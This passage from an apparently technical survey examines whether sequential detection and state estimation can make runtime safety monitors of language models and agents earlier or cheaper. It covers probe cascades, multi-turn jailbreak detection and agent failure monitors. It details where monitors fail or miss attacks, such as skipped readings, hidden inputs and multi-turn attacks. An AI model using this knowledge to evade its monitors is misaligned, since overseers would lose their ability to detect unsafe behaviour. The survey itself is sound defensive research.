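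Suppose scores average 1 when the model is safe and 3 when it is unsafe, so the allowance is 2. Suppose also that the limit is 4 and the model becomes unsafe at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Score − 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The alarm comes at step 8, three steps after the change. A fixed threshold could not have detected this change without a false alarm, because the score at step 2 was as high as any that followed.

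A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. When the evidence is the logarithm of the factors, the approximate relations are

average time between false alarms ≈ e^h

average delay ≈ h/D,

where h is the limit and D is the average evidence per reading after the change. In the two-state example, D is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75. One false alarm per 100 readings requires a limit of 4.6 and gives a delay of about 6 readings. One per 10,000 requires a limit of 9.2 and gives a delay of about 12. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 therefore only doubles the delay. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no rule can do substantially better.

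These formulas also show how much longer detection takes when a monitor skips tokens. If it read only every tenth token and still allowed one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, it would need about 9 readings to detect the change, which would take 92 tokens instead of 12. The added delay would be smaller if neighbouring readings mostly repeated each other. A forecast can't replace the missing readings, because evidence of an unexpected change has to come from the real model.

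### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Itkin tested these ideas on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the hallucinated tokens. Of the 2,700 test responses, 943 contained a hallucination. The detectors used 33 features per token, including text statistics and token probabilities, but no activations. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for these features. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible average delay is therefore ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens, but the real detectors were much slower.

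| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The slowest and fastest detectors differed in delay by 19.3 tokens. Itkin attributes 12.9 of these to the nonlinear classifier's better scores and 4.5 to accumulation. The remaining 1.9 could be chance. The fastest detector also caught the fewest hallucinations, so the delays were measured on different sets of responses. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

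Even the successful alarms would often come too late, since a hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average. The allowed rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens was also generous, since it amounts to more than one for every harmless response of typical length.

The detectors didn't reach the theoretical minimum mainly because the learned score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. Recalibrating the score can't recover the rest. Adding features based on five extra responses to the same prompt didn't help either. Itkin suggests that probes of the model's internal state might separate true from hallucinated text better, though the study didn't test this.

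A well-chosen fixed threshold can also compete with more elaborate tests. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the threshold on whole sequences, much as in conformal prediction, so that false alarms don't build up. The sequences monitored in deployment must again resemble the calibration set, including in length.

One comparison tested this fixed threshold against sequential tests that learn how scores are distributed at each step. On mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, the sequential tests caught more wrong answers, but much later. The fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. It was also faster on two sets of harmful exchanges, though it caught more harmful exchanges than the sequential tests in only one of the sets and fewer in the other.

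The quality of the score mattered more than the alarm rule. With a target of 30% false alarms, monitors caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when they used a separate grading model, and about half when they used Mistral's own token probabilities. A developer should therefore improve the probe before the alarm rule. Accumulating evidence across steps is most likely to help when the evidence at each step is weak but persists for many steps.

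### Accumulating forecast errors

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports this pattern in AI agents. Its monitor reads records of each step, such as the text, tool calls and their results, but no activations. A small recurrent network, fitted only to successful runs, forecasts the next step's record, and CUSUM adds up unusually large forecast errors. These errors play the same role as a Kalman filter's innovations, so a data-assimilation monitor could use the same kind of alarm.

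In 1,002 of the study's 2,823 runs, which had deliberately introduced failures, Dubey compared the forecasting monitor with a simpler one that judged each step by its distance from normal steps. The forecasting monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the failure began, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more. But the simpler monitor had neither a forecast nor a memory, so this comparison doesn't show how much the forecast contributed. Many failures also end too quickly for accumulation to help. In an outside collection of agent runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and neither monitor caught any of those.

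The forecasts depended heavily on the model that produced the training runs. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B and applied to Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. Recalibrating it on Llama increased its AUROC to 0.885. Xie recommends also running change detection across conversations to notice when a model's behaviour has shifted, and suspending old calibration guarantees when that happens.

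Simple checks did better than the monitor on some tasks. One check, which recomputed the agent's stated total from its tool results, caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

### Looking ahead in a conversation

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin et al., 2026) aims to detect jailbreaks spread over several innocent-looking messages. At each turn, the system reads one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and compresses its 3,584 numbers to 69. A small transformer forecasts how these numbers will change, given the user's messages. A classifier converts each state into a risk score, and CUSUM adds up the log-odds.

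When the total is high but still below the limit, SafeDream simulates 16 possible futures, each three turns long. In eight of them, the user's messages come from past attacks, and in the other eight they come from harmless conversations. If the total rises much further in the attack futures, the system raises an alarm early.

Yan and colleagues measured the lead, which is the number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. On three benchmarks, SafeDream's average lead was 1.06 to 1.20 turns, compared with at most 0.55 for eight other methods. They also removed parts of the system, with these results on their main benchmark:

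| Version | Lead in turns | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 89% | 7.9% |
| No simulated futures | 0.53 | 75% | 10.2% |
| No forecasting model | 0.30 | 83% | 9.8% |
| No CUSUM | 1.49 | 94% | 13.8% |
| Attack futures only | 1.01 | 86% | 25.6% |

The simulated futures appear to double the lead, which is the best evidence here that forecasting gives earlier warning. However, the comparison probably changed something else too. The simulations can only add alarms, so removing them should have reduced false alarms or left them the same, but the false alarm rate rose. The classifier also trains on simulated states, which may explain the rise. Removing the forecasting model has a similar problem, because it also removes the system's memory of earlier turns.

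How early the alarm comes also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. Yan and colleagues required at least two of three automated judges to call it harmful. When one judge was enough, SafeDream's alarm came 1.53 turns too late on average, and the other methods they compared were even later. All the experiments used a single model with 7 billion parameters.

### Anticipating harm within a reply

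The monitor in *AERIC* predicts harmful text a few tokens ahead, rather than several turns ahead. It combines three scores. The first is trained to be high when harmful text will begin within a fixed number of tokens. The second detects signs of a safe, supportive reply and lowers the total. The third measures whether the reply is moving away from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies.

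The forecast was the weakest part of the system. By itself, it had an AUROC of 0.684 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations with implicit harm, and 0.687 on a set of harmful advice. Adding the score for safe replies raised these to 0.699 and 0.843, and all three scores together reached 0.714 and 0.858. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate model that checks text as it appears, scored 0.683 and 0.822. These figures use the score at the end of each reply, so they don't measure how well the system detects harm before a reply is finished.

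A second test measured how early the alarms came. AERIC raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens of Qwen3-8B's reply for 64% of harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard. AERIC added 2.3% to the generation time, while Qwen3Guard, which is a separate model, added 79%. But AERIC's alarm came within eight tokens for 58% of requests, so it may often have recognised the request without forecasting anything about the reply. The test also counted alarms whether or not the reply turned out to be harmful, and it didn't match the two monitors' false-alarm rates.

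### Estimating the chance of staying safe

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) forecasts an agent's behaviour with a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. People define the states with yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. ProbGuard estimates the probabilities from recorded runs and intervenes when the chance of never reaching an unsafe state falls below a threshold.

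For example, suppose an agent in the kitchen turns off the stove with probability 0.8 and leaves it on and walks out with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a hazard. If k is the chance of staying safe from inside the kitchen and a is the chance from outside,

k = 0.8 + 0.2a

a = 0.7k.

The solution is k = 0.93 and a = 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen, before it broke any rule.

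In a driving simulator controlled by a system other than a language model, a threshold of 0.3 gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.7 gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but raised false alarms in every safe test case. Long warning times mean little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raised an alarm constantly would also give long warnings.

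Wang and colleagues also tested a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Their results show that the monitor's response to an alarm can matter as much as the alarm's timing. Without monitoring, 41% of the agent's runs were unsafe and it completed 59% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 3%, but it also reduced task completion to 10%. Warning the agent and letting it reconsider gave a better balance, with 14% unsafe runs and 48% of tasks completed.

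Each Markov chain came from only 30 recorded runs, while the formal guarantee requires at least 185. The guarantee also holds only if the chosen conditions capture everything relevant to the next step.

The systems in this section differ in what they read and how they use it:

| Source | Readings | Forecast | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itkin | Text features and token probabilities | None | CUSUM or recurrent network |
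| Schirmer and colleagues | Scores from a separate model | None | None |
| Dubey | Records of agent steps | Next step's record | CUSUM |
| Yan and colleagues | Activations from one layer | Compressed state, up to three turns ahead | CUSUM |
| *AERIC* | Activations from one layer | Whether harm will begin soon | Moving average |
| Wang and colleagues | Conditions defined by people | Chance of staying safe | None |

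Only the SafeDream evaluation compared warning time with and without the forecast, and that comparison has the flaw described above. None of the systems uses a forecast to estimate unread activations.

### Seconds or steps?

A monitor that accumulates evidence also has to forget it at some rate. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, shows that measuring this rate in seconds can make an agent monitor useless. One of Modgil's test monitors adds 0.15 to a total after each failed action, halves the total every 150 seconds, caps it at 1 and raises an alarm at 0.7. If 30% of actions fail, the total tends towards

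0.3 × 0.15 / (1 − 2^(−gap/150)),

where the gap is the number of seconds between actions. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, the formula gives 6.5, so the total stays near its cap and the alarm is almost constant. With a gap of 60 seconds, it gives 0.19, and the alarm never sounds. The agent makes the same mistakes in both cases.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent with different time gaps between actions. With no gap, this monitor went into constant alarm in all 20 runs, and with gaps of a minute or more it stayed silent in all 20. A CUSUM that subtracted its allowance once per action raised alarms at the same actions whatever the gap. It still fired many times in a typical run, because its total, G, stayed above the limit. A better rule raises one alarm when G crosses the limit and doesn't raise another until G has fallen well below the limit and crossed it again. In Modgil's tests,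 that rule produced at most three alarms per run.

In five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, the median gap was 1.53 seconds, well within the range that caused constant alarms. Modgil later corrected the claim that this is typical of coding agents. In a slower system with more capable models and shorter sessions, too little evidence accumulated to cause constant alarms. Developers would need to know an agent's speed and session length to predict which failure will occur.

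ProbGuard doesn't have this problem because it recalculates the risk from the current state. AERIC's moving average avoids it by updating once per token. Counting tokens also suits a monitor of internal states, since a model's activations change when it processes text, not while it waits for a tool. Counting actions is less precise because one action may involve ten tokens of reasoning and the next ten thousand.

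## Would state estimation make monitoring cheaper?

Data assimilation is worthwhile when making a forecast takes fewer resources than collecting the readings it replaces. A weather service, for example, can't put a sensor in every cubic kilometre of air. But a language model's activations are already in memory when a probe needs them, so forecasting them would save much less.

### Operations per token

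*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates the computation needed to monitor Llama-3.3-70B. This is a dense model, meaning it uses all 70 billion weights for every token. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations. Attention adds only about 4% to this for a 4,000-token input.

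The residual vectors of this model have 8,192 entries. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per entry, or 16,384 operations.

Suppose the monitor compresses each vector to 40 dimensions, as Carson and Reisizadeh did, and runs a Kalman filter on the result. The compression takes 40 dot products, or about 655,000 operations. Forecasting the covariance matrix takes two multiplications of 40-by-40 matrices, or another 256,000 operations. The other steps are small, so the total is about 0.9 million.

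| Computation | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 16,384 |
| Compression to 40 dimensions and Kalman filter | 0.9 million |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter monitor | 16 billion |
| The 70-billion-parameter model itself | 140 billion |
| Ensemble of 20 copies of the model | 2,800 billion |

The filter adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the model's own computation, but it takes about 56 times as many operations as the probe whose readings it would let the monitor skip. The compression also requires the whole vector from that layer, so a monitor that compressed at every token would still have to read the full vector each time.

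An engineer can reduce the monitor's computation by calculating the gains in advance, if the matrices are constant and the readings follow a fixed schedule. The monitor then needs only 3,200 operations to forecast the 40 numbers, in place of a probe reading that takes 16,384. The saving is less than a ten-millionth of the model's computation.

The monitor could avoid a surrogate's errors by using the model itself to make the forecasts. An ensemble filter with 20 members would then need about 20 times the compute of running the model alone. Weather services accept this much extra computation because they have no other way to learn the state of the atmosphere, but an operator can read the model's activations directly.

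### Energy and data movement

Operation counts can be misleading, because computers use most of their energy on things other than arithmetic. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia B300, a recent data-centre chip. Serving one user, the chip used 994 millijoules per token, of which only 0.89 went to arithmetic. The rest went mainly to software overhead and to loading weights and stored keys and values from external memory. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are developing a competing chip, and they ran standard serving software without special tuning. They estimate that tuning would roughly halve the gap, which would still leave arithmetic as a tiny share of the energy used.

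Sharing the chip among 16 users reduced the energy per token to 347 millijoules, because each load of the weights served all of them. An ensemble of 16 copies might similarly use only about six times the energy of one copy on an otherwise idle chip. A busy server already shares its weights among many users, so an ensemble there would not get this energy saving.

Running a probe beside the model is efficient because the activation it needs is already loaded. A small filter could run there too, but its overhead would depend more on how engineers integrated it into the serving software than on its 0.9 million operations.

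Moving activations to another machine uses a lot of bandwidth. At two bytes per number, one residual vector of Llama-3.3-70B takes 16 kilobytes, and the vectors from all 80 layers take 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes per thousand tokens. A monitor on a separate machine could avoid most of this traffic by receiving a few readings and estimating the rest. But the operator could instead compute the probe scores on the machine running the model and send only those, at two bytes each. For later analysis, the operator can recompute the activations from a saved token log.

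Storage is a bigger problem in training probes than in running them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. Google's researchers largely avoided this cost by switching to a probe that averages scores within ten-token windows and keeps the highest average. It worked on long prompts after training only on short ones.

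### Labels and outside access

State estimation could also save money if it reduced the need for labelled examples. A surrogate that forecasts activations needs no labels because the recorded activations serve as its training targets. But classifying an estimated activation as, for example, "harmful" still requires a probe, which needs labels, as does a two-state filter.

Probes already need few labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on examples that GPT-4o wrote, and found that adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved them markedly. Google trained its Gemini probes on 3,175 examples. A state-estimation filter doesn't supply the labels that are hard to get, such as labels for intent.

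An outsider has no activations to read, so estimation would add computation instead of saving it. If the surrogate were a language model with 8 billion parameters, running it on the transcript would take 16 billion operations per token.

### Escalating to expensive monitors

State estimation could save the most computation by reducing calls to a second language model that reads and judges the conversation. An 8-billion-parameter monitor that checked everything would add about 11% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, and a monitor as large as the model would double it. The filter in the table would save as much computation as it uses if it let the smaller monitor skip one token in about 17,000.

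Developers already avoid most of this computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight monitor checks everything and escalates only some cases. McKenzie and colleagues tested one for "high-stakes" conversations, where the model's answer could cause significant harm. Their probe used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Its average AUROC over six outside datasets was above 0.91, similar to that of separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

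The cascade used a language model to judge the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two monitors' scores. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor that judged every conversation did no better than a cascade that used it for 40% of them. Adding the probe often gave the same AUROC with a half to a third of the compute. Even a 1-billion-parameter monitor that was worse than the probe improved the result when the two were combined, so they evidently made different mistakes.

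The rule for choosing which cases to escalate would need to change in practice. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score was a reasonable place to look for doubtful cases. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and the monitor would escalate the wrong cases.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic reduced the computation used by its monitors in stages. An earlier system added 23% to the computation of the model it guarded. A more robust replacement, which judged each reply together with its prompt, used about 50% more computation than the earlier system. Anthropic then had a smaller language model screen traffic first and escalate about 10% of it to the main one. Together with more efficient models and software, this cut the monitoring computation by a factor of 5.4.

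Most of the remaining cost came from the small model, because it had to read everything. If it costs 1 unit per exchange and the large one costs 3, the average is

1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units,

and the small model accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the small model with a linear probe removes nearly all of that share. The final system, which also uses a probe in its second stage, cost an eighth as much as the version without probes and less than a fortieth as much as the system that judged every exchange in full. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks it was the most robust system Anthropic tested.

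These figures suggest that little is left to save. Applying the 23% and the 50% increase to the same model gives an overhead of about 35% for the full system, and a fortieth of that is just under 1%. This estimate is rough because the stages guarded different models, but it implies that even a filter that made every remaining call unnecessary would reduce the combined compute of model and monitor by only about 1%.

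### Probes in production at Google

Google has also deployed probes, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares them with language models prompted to do the same job. The table gives some of the results. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary prompts counting ten times as much as missed attacks.

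| Monitor | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Chosen probe (ten-token windows) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
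| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

The moving average is the only one of these monitors that works as a simple filter, and it had the highest overall error. It caught nearly all the long attacks, which the plain average missed because the harmless text around them diluted their scores. But it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Because the monitor keeps the average's highest value, a longer text gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. In a cascade, each false alarm could trigger an expensive call.

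The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model. Google's cascade passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the confidence intervals overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts were equally long, a fiftieth of the cost would correspond to sending 2% of them.

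Google's tests covered only prompts, so they don't show whether a monitor could flag a reply partway through. A filter might be more useful for monitoring replies, because evidence arrives over time. But an attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, can also run with a small, constant amount of computation per token. For each set of weights, it stores just two running totals, the sum of the weighted scores and the sum of the weights. Each new token adds to both, and dividing the first by the second gives the current result.

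A filter would make a cascade cheaper only if it left fewer doubtful cases than the probe alone while catching as many attacks. If it cut escalations from 10% to 5%, for example, it would halve the cost of the second stage. Neither Google nor McKenzie and colleagues tested this. Song and colleagues' two-state filter improved the stated probabilities, which matter for choosing thresholds, but simple recalibration gave much of the same benefit.

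### Spending more on harder inputs

A probe can also use less computation on easy cases. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms that depend on products of two to five activations. These terms can detect combinations that a weighted sum misses. The monitor evaluates the terms in order and stops once the probability is far enough from 0.5. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, it stops after the linear part if that part rates a prompt at 0.95, but goes on to the next term if the rating is 0.6.

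On Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the full version has about 1.4 million. The full version raised the F1 score for detecting harmful prompts from 86.9 to 88.5. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and a perfect score is 100. Stopping early often gave about the same accuracy as the full version while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe.

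Both versions scored at least as high as GPT-4o-mini (86.6) and much higher than Llama-Guard-3-8B (76.9), a dedicated safety model. However, the probes were trained on data from the same collection as the test, and the language models had not been tuned for it.

Stopping early saves little computation compared with what the model already uses. Running all the terms takes about 2.8 million operations once per prompt, while the model takes about 54 billion for every token, so an operator could run them all on every prompt and not notice the difference. Stopping early saves much more computation when the next step is a call to a language model.

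### Filling gaps in a software monitor

The closest precedent for using estimation to take fewer readings comes from software engineering. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) studies monitors that check whether a running program obeys a rule. Reporting every relevant event to the monitor slows the program down. The monitor can ignore some events to limit the delay, but it may then miss the one that breaks the rule.

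The test case was a simulated Mars rover that carried out commands from the ground. Every command had to eventually succeed, with no failure before then. A small state machine checked this rule, changing state as events arrived. A hidden Markov model described which events the program tended to produce next.

The filter stores a probability for each combination of program state and rule-checker state. After each observed event, it updates the program-state probabilities by Bayes' rule and moves the rule checker accordingly. At a gap, it moves the rule checker for every event that could have occurred and weights the results by their probabilities. If the length of the gap is unknown, it also averages over the possible lengths.

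A simplified model in the paper shows how this works. After the rover dispatches a command to an instrument, the next event is an outcome with probability 0.93, and 97% of outcomes are successes. Otherwise the command has been lost, and the next event is a new command. If the monitor skips the event after a dispatch, the probability that it missed a success is

0.93 × 0.97 = 0.90.

A later reading can settle most of the doubt about the skipped event. If the monitor then reads a new command, the skipped event must have been an outcome, because in this model a new command can follow an outcome but can't directly follow another command. The probability of success rises to 0.97. If the monitor reads a dispatch instead, the skipped event was a new command and the earlier command was lost.

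Stoller and colleagues generated 200 runs of the simulated rover, with an average of 587 events each. About half obeyed the rule. In the others, about 30% of commands failed or disappeared. The researchers chose a hidden Markov model with six states, fitted its probabilities to half of the runs, and tested it on the rest after replacing 47% of the events with gaps.

They grouped the test cases by the filter's estimated probability that the rule held, then compared each group's average probability with the share of its cases that obeyed the rule. The average difference was 0.02 for the filter and 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

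This is an impressive result for a monitor that missed nearly half of the events, but the difference measures only calibration, so a monitor that always output the overall success rate would also have had a difference close to zero. The test was also favourable because its runs came from the same simulator as the training runs, and the researchers used the complete records to work out which command each gap belonged to. They don't report how long the filter took to run, so it isn't clear that estimating the missing events added less overhead than recording them would have.

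The method suits a program with a few known states and a clear list of events. For language models, the closest equivalent is the log of an AI agent's tool calls, and a filter could fill gaps in it the same way. For activations, the states would have to be learned, and skipping readings would be worthwhile only if each one took a lot of compute, as a verdict from a language-model judge does.

### Choosing when to take the next reading

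A monitor with a limited budget could use the filter's variance to decide when to call the judge. Suppose it tracks one slowly changing risk score. Each step adds 0.1 to the variance, the judge's readings have a noise variance of 1, and the monitor calls the judge when its own variance reaches 1. The reading reduces the variance to

1 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5,

and five steps later it is back at 1. The monitor therefore calls the judge at every fifth step. If the conversation becomes less predictable and each step adds 0.25, the monitor calls it at every second step.

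The schedule adapts only if the monitor can detect that the conversation has become less predictable. With constant matrices, a Kalman filter's variance doesn't depend on the readings, so the rule produces a schedule that is fixed in advance. To adapt, the monitor would need process noise that depends on the input, or a switching model in which the readings change the probabilities of the regimes.

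Variance alone is also a poor guide to whether to take a reading, because a very uncertain score can be so low that no plausible value would be dangerous. A better rule uses the probability that the score is above the danger level. If the danger level is 3 and the estimate is 2, that probability is about 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 16% with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that escalates above 5% would call the judge only in the second case. With only a probe score and no uncertainty, it couldn't distinguish the two cases.

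Engineers use similar methods for physical equipment. *Two-stage monitoring design and budgeted condition-based maintenance for LED lighting systems* (2026) uses an ensemble Kalman filter to track how lighting degrades. A budget limits which points a technician measures on each visit, and between visits the filter only forecasts.

No one seems to have published a test of variance-timed readings on a language model. The cascades from McKenzie and colleagues and from Google are the most similar, since they escalate when a probe is uncertain. But they evaluate each input only once, and their uncertainty doesn't grow between readings.

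A test would have to include cases in which the filter's model is wrong, because the rule then takes too few readings. Suppose each step adds 0.25 to the variance but the monitor assumes 0.1. It still calls the judge at every fifth step and calculates that the variance never exceeds 1, while the true variance climbs to 2 before each call. A developer could eventually detect the error from the innovations, because their average normalised square would be 1.5 instead of 1. But collecting that evidence would take longer with only one reading every five steps. Adding some readings at random times could shorten the delay, but would reduce the savings.

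## Where does the analogy with weather forecasting break?

### Physical laws and fitted rules

Weather models start from physical laws that don't change, such as the conservation of energy. Developers have no such laws for a language model, so they fit the surrogate to recorded activations, and the rule it imitates changes whenever they retrain the model. This is why the switching systems described earlier transferred poorly between model families.

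Developers know more about the system they are modeling than forecasters do. Weather models have to approximate anything smaller than their grid spacing, such as individual clouds, but a language model's weights and software specify its computation completely. Developers lack only a surrogate that takes less compute to run. They can run the full model to produce as much training data for the surrogate as their compute budget allows, without sensor errors, and then measure the surrogate's mistakes on new conversations before release.

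Refitting doesn't help with conditions that are missing from the data. The laws of motion still apply to a hurricane stronger than any on record, whereas a fitted rule may fail in a conversation unlike those it was fitted to. Dangerous conversations are rare, so ordinary recordings would contain few of them. But unlike forecasters, developers can create unusual cases and add them to the training data.

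### A complete record

Forecasters estimate the state of the air over the open ocean because few instruments measure it. The operator of a language model can read any activation or recompute it later from the token log, so the main reason for estimating the model's internal state is much weaker.

A complete record of a model's activations makes an estimator far easier to test than one for the weather. Forecasters never see the true state of the whole atmosphere, so they have to judge an estimate against other imperfect measurements or run experiments in a simulated atmosphere. An operator can compare a filter's estimates with the recorded activations from a real conversation and check whether 90% of the true values fall within the filter's 90% intervals, both overall and along the directions that safety probes measure.

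An operator can also restart a conversation from the same point many times, which forecasters can't do with real weather. If 30 of 100 continuations end in a harmful reply, the right forecast at that point was about 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.05. Song and colleagues did this with four continuations per unfinished solution. The standard error for any one solution can then be as large as 0.25, so a serious test would need many more continuations.

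### What the numbers mean

Temperature has a definition and a unit, and two laboratories with good thermometers will agree on it. A probe for "intent" measures whatever separated the examples someone labelled intentional from the rest. Jayabahu's "truth" probes showed that what a probe measures can be far from the property it is named after.

Fitting a state-space model doesn't solve this problem. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the classic control theory result that input and output data can't determine which coordinates describe a hidden state. An engineer could describe the moving object in the earlier example by its velocity and position, or by its velocity and next position. With the matrices adjusted to match, both descriptions predict identical readings. A surrogate could therefore forecast perfectly even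 if none of its variables corresponded to a concept that people use.

Researchers can at least test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models predict sequences from hidden Markov models. They looked for signals in the activations, then altered those signals to see whether the predictions changed. Some information was present in earlier layers, but later computation bypassed it. A probe on those layers would have been highly accurate even though the information it read had little effect on the output.

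If altering a signal changes the model's behaviour as expected, that is good evidence that the model uses the signal, but it doesn't establish that "intent" is the right name for it. Labels are easier to verify for variables that can be checked against a log, such as whether the user authorised a deletion or whether an instruction came from a web page. These facts were often established much earlier in the conversation, so they also suit a method that carries information forward.

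### Messages from outside

Tomorrow's weather depends mostly on today's air and on influences, such as sunlight, that forecasters can calculate in advance. But a conversation can change completely when a user sends a message or a tool returns a document, and the model's earlier activations don't determine what that new text will say.

New text is a less serious problem for estimating the model's current state than it seems, because the monitor can read the text when the model does. Control engineers add known inputs to the forecast. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) note in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that a known input does not change their estimation results. If the system is linear, the inputs may even be of a kind not used in training. Sattar and colleagues trained their networks with random inputs and tested them with a slowly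 growing wave, and the estimates remained accurate.

A language model isn't linear, so the surrogate's forecast will probably be worst just after a long or surprising message. The filter should then trust its next reading more. In the earlier example with Q/R = 0.01, each reading had a weight of 0.095. If a new message adds process noise as large as the sensor noise, the weight of the next reading should rise to

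(0.095 + 1) / (0.095 + 1 + 1) = 0.52.

A moving average with a fixed weight would take many more tokens to catch up. Developers could estimate the extra noise from recorded conversations, perhaps separately for user messages and tool results.

Inputs hidden from the monitor are harder to deal with. Suppose a sensor measures an object's position, and a hidden input can also move the object any distance at each step. If the object's velocity is 1 and the input moves it back by 1 each step, its position never changes. The readings are the same as for an object at rest with no hidden input, so no number of readings can reveal the velocity. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) uses a stricter property, strong observability, which rules out such cases. A system is strongly observable if no hidden inputs can make a nonzero starting state produce only zero readings.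 This is a reason to log every tool result a language model receives, since any missing result is a hidden input.

Forecasts of future behaviour remain limited even with a complete log, because that behaviour depends on messages nobody has sent yet. Simulating several possible conversations, as SafeDream does, helps only if the simulated users are realistic.

### The monitored model may already be a filter

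Unlike the atmosphere, a language model may itself be estimating something whenever it predicts text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a blog post by the researchers who first reported this effect, explains the idea with a source that endlessly repeats three steps, writing 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 depending on a coin flip.

Suppose a reader joins at a random point and sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or a coin flip that came up 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If the next symbol is also 1, the reader knows that it was the coin flip, because a fixed 0 always follows a coin flip. If the next symbol is 0, the two possibilities become equally likely:

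2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

The reader runs the same kind of filter as the safe-or-unsafe monitor, but with three states. The set of probabilities at each point is called a belief state. A model that predicts such a source as well as possible needs to compute something equivalent to this belief state.

To test whether transformers do this, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained one with four layers and 64 numbers per vector on text from a different three-state source, chosen because its possible belief states form an intricate fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal closely. Shuffling which beliefs belonged to which inputs made the map send every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fit wasn't an artefact of the regression.

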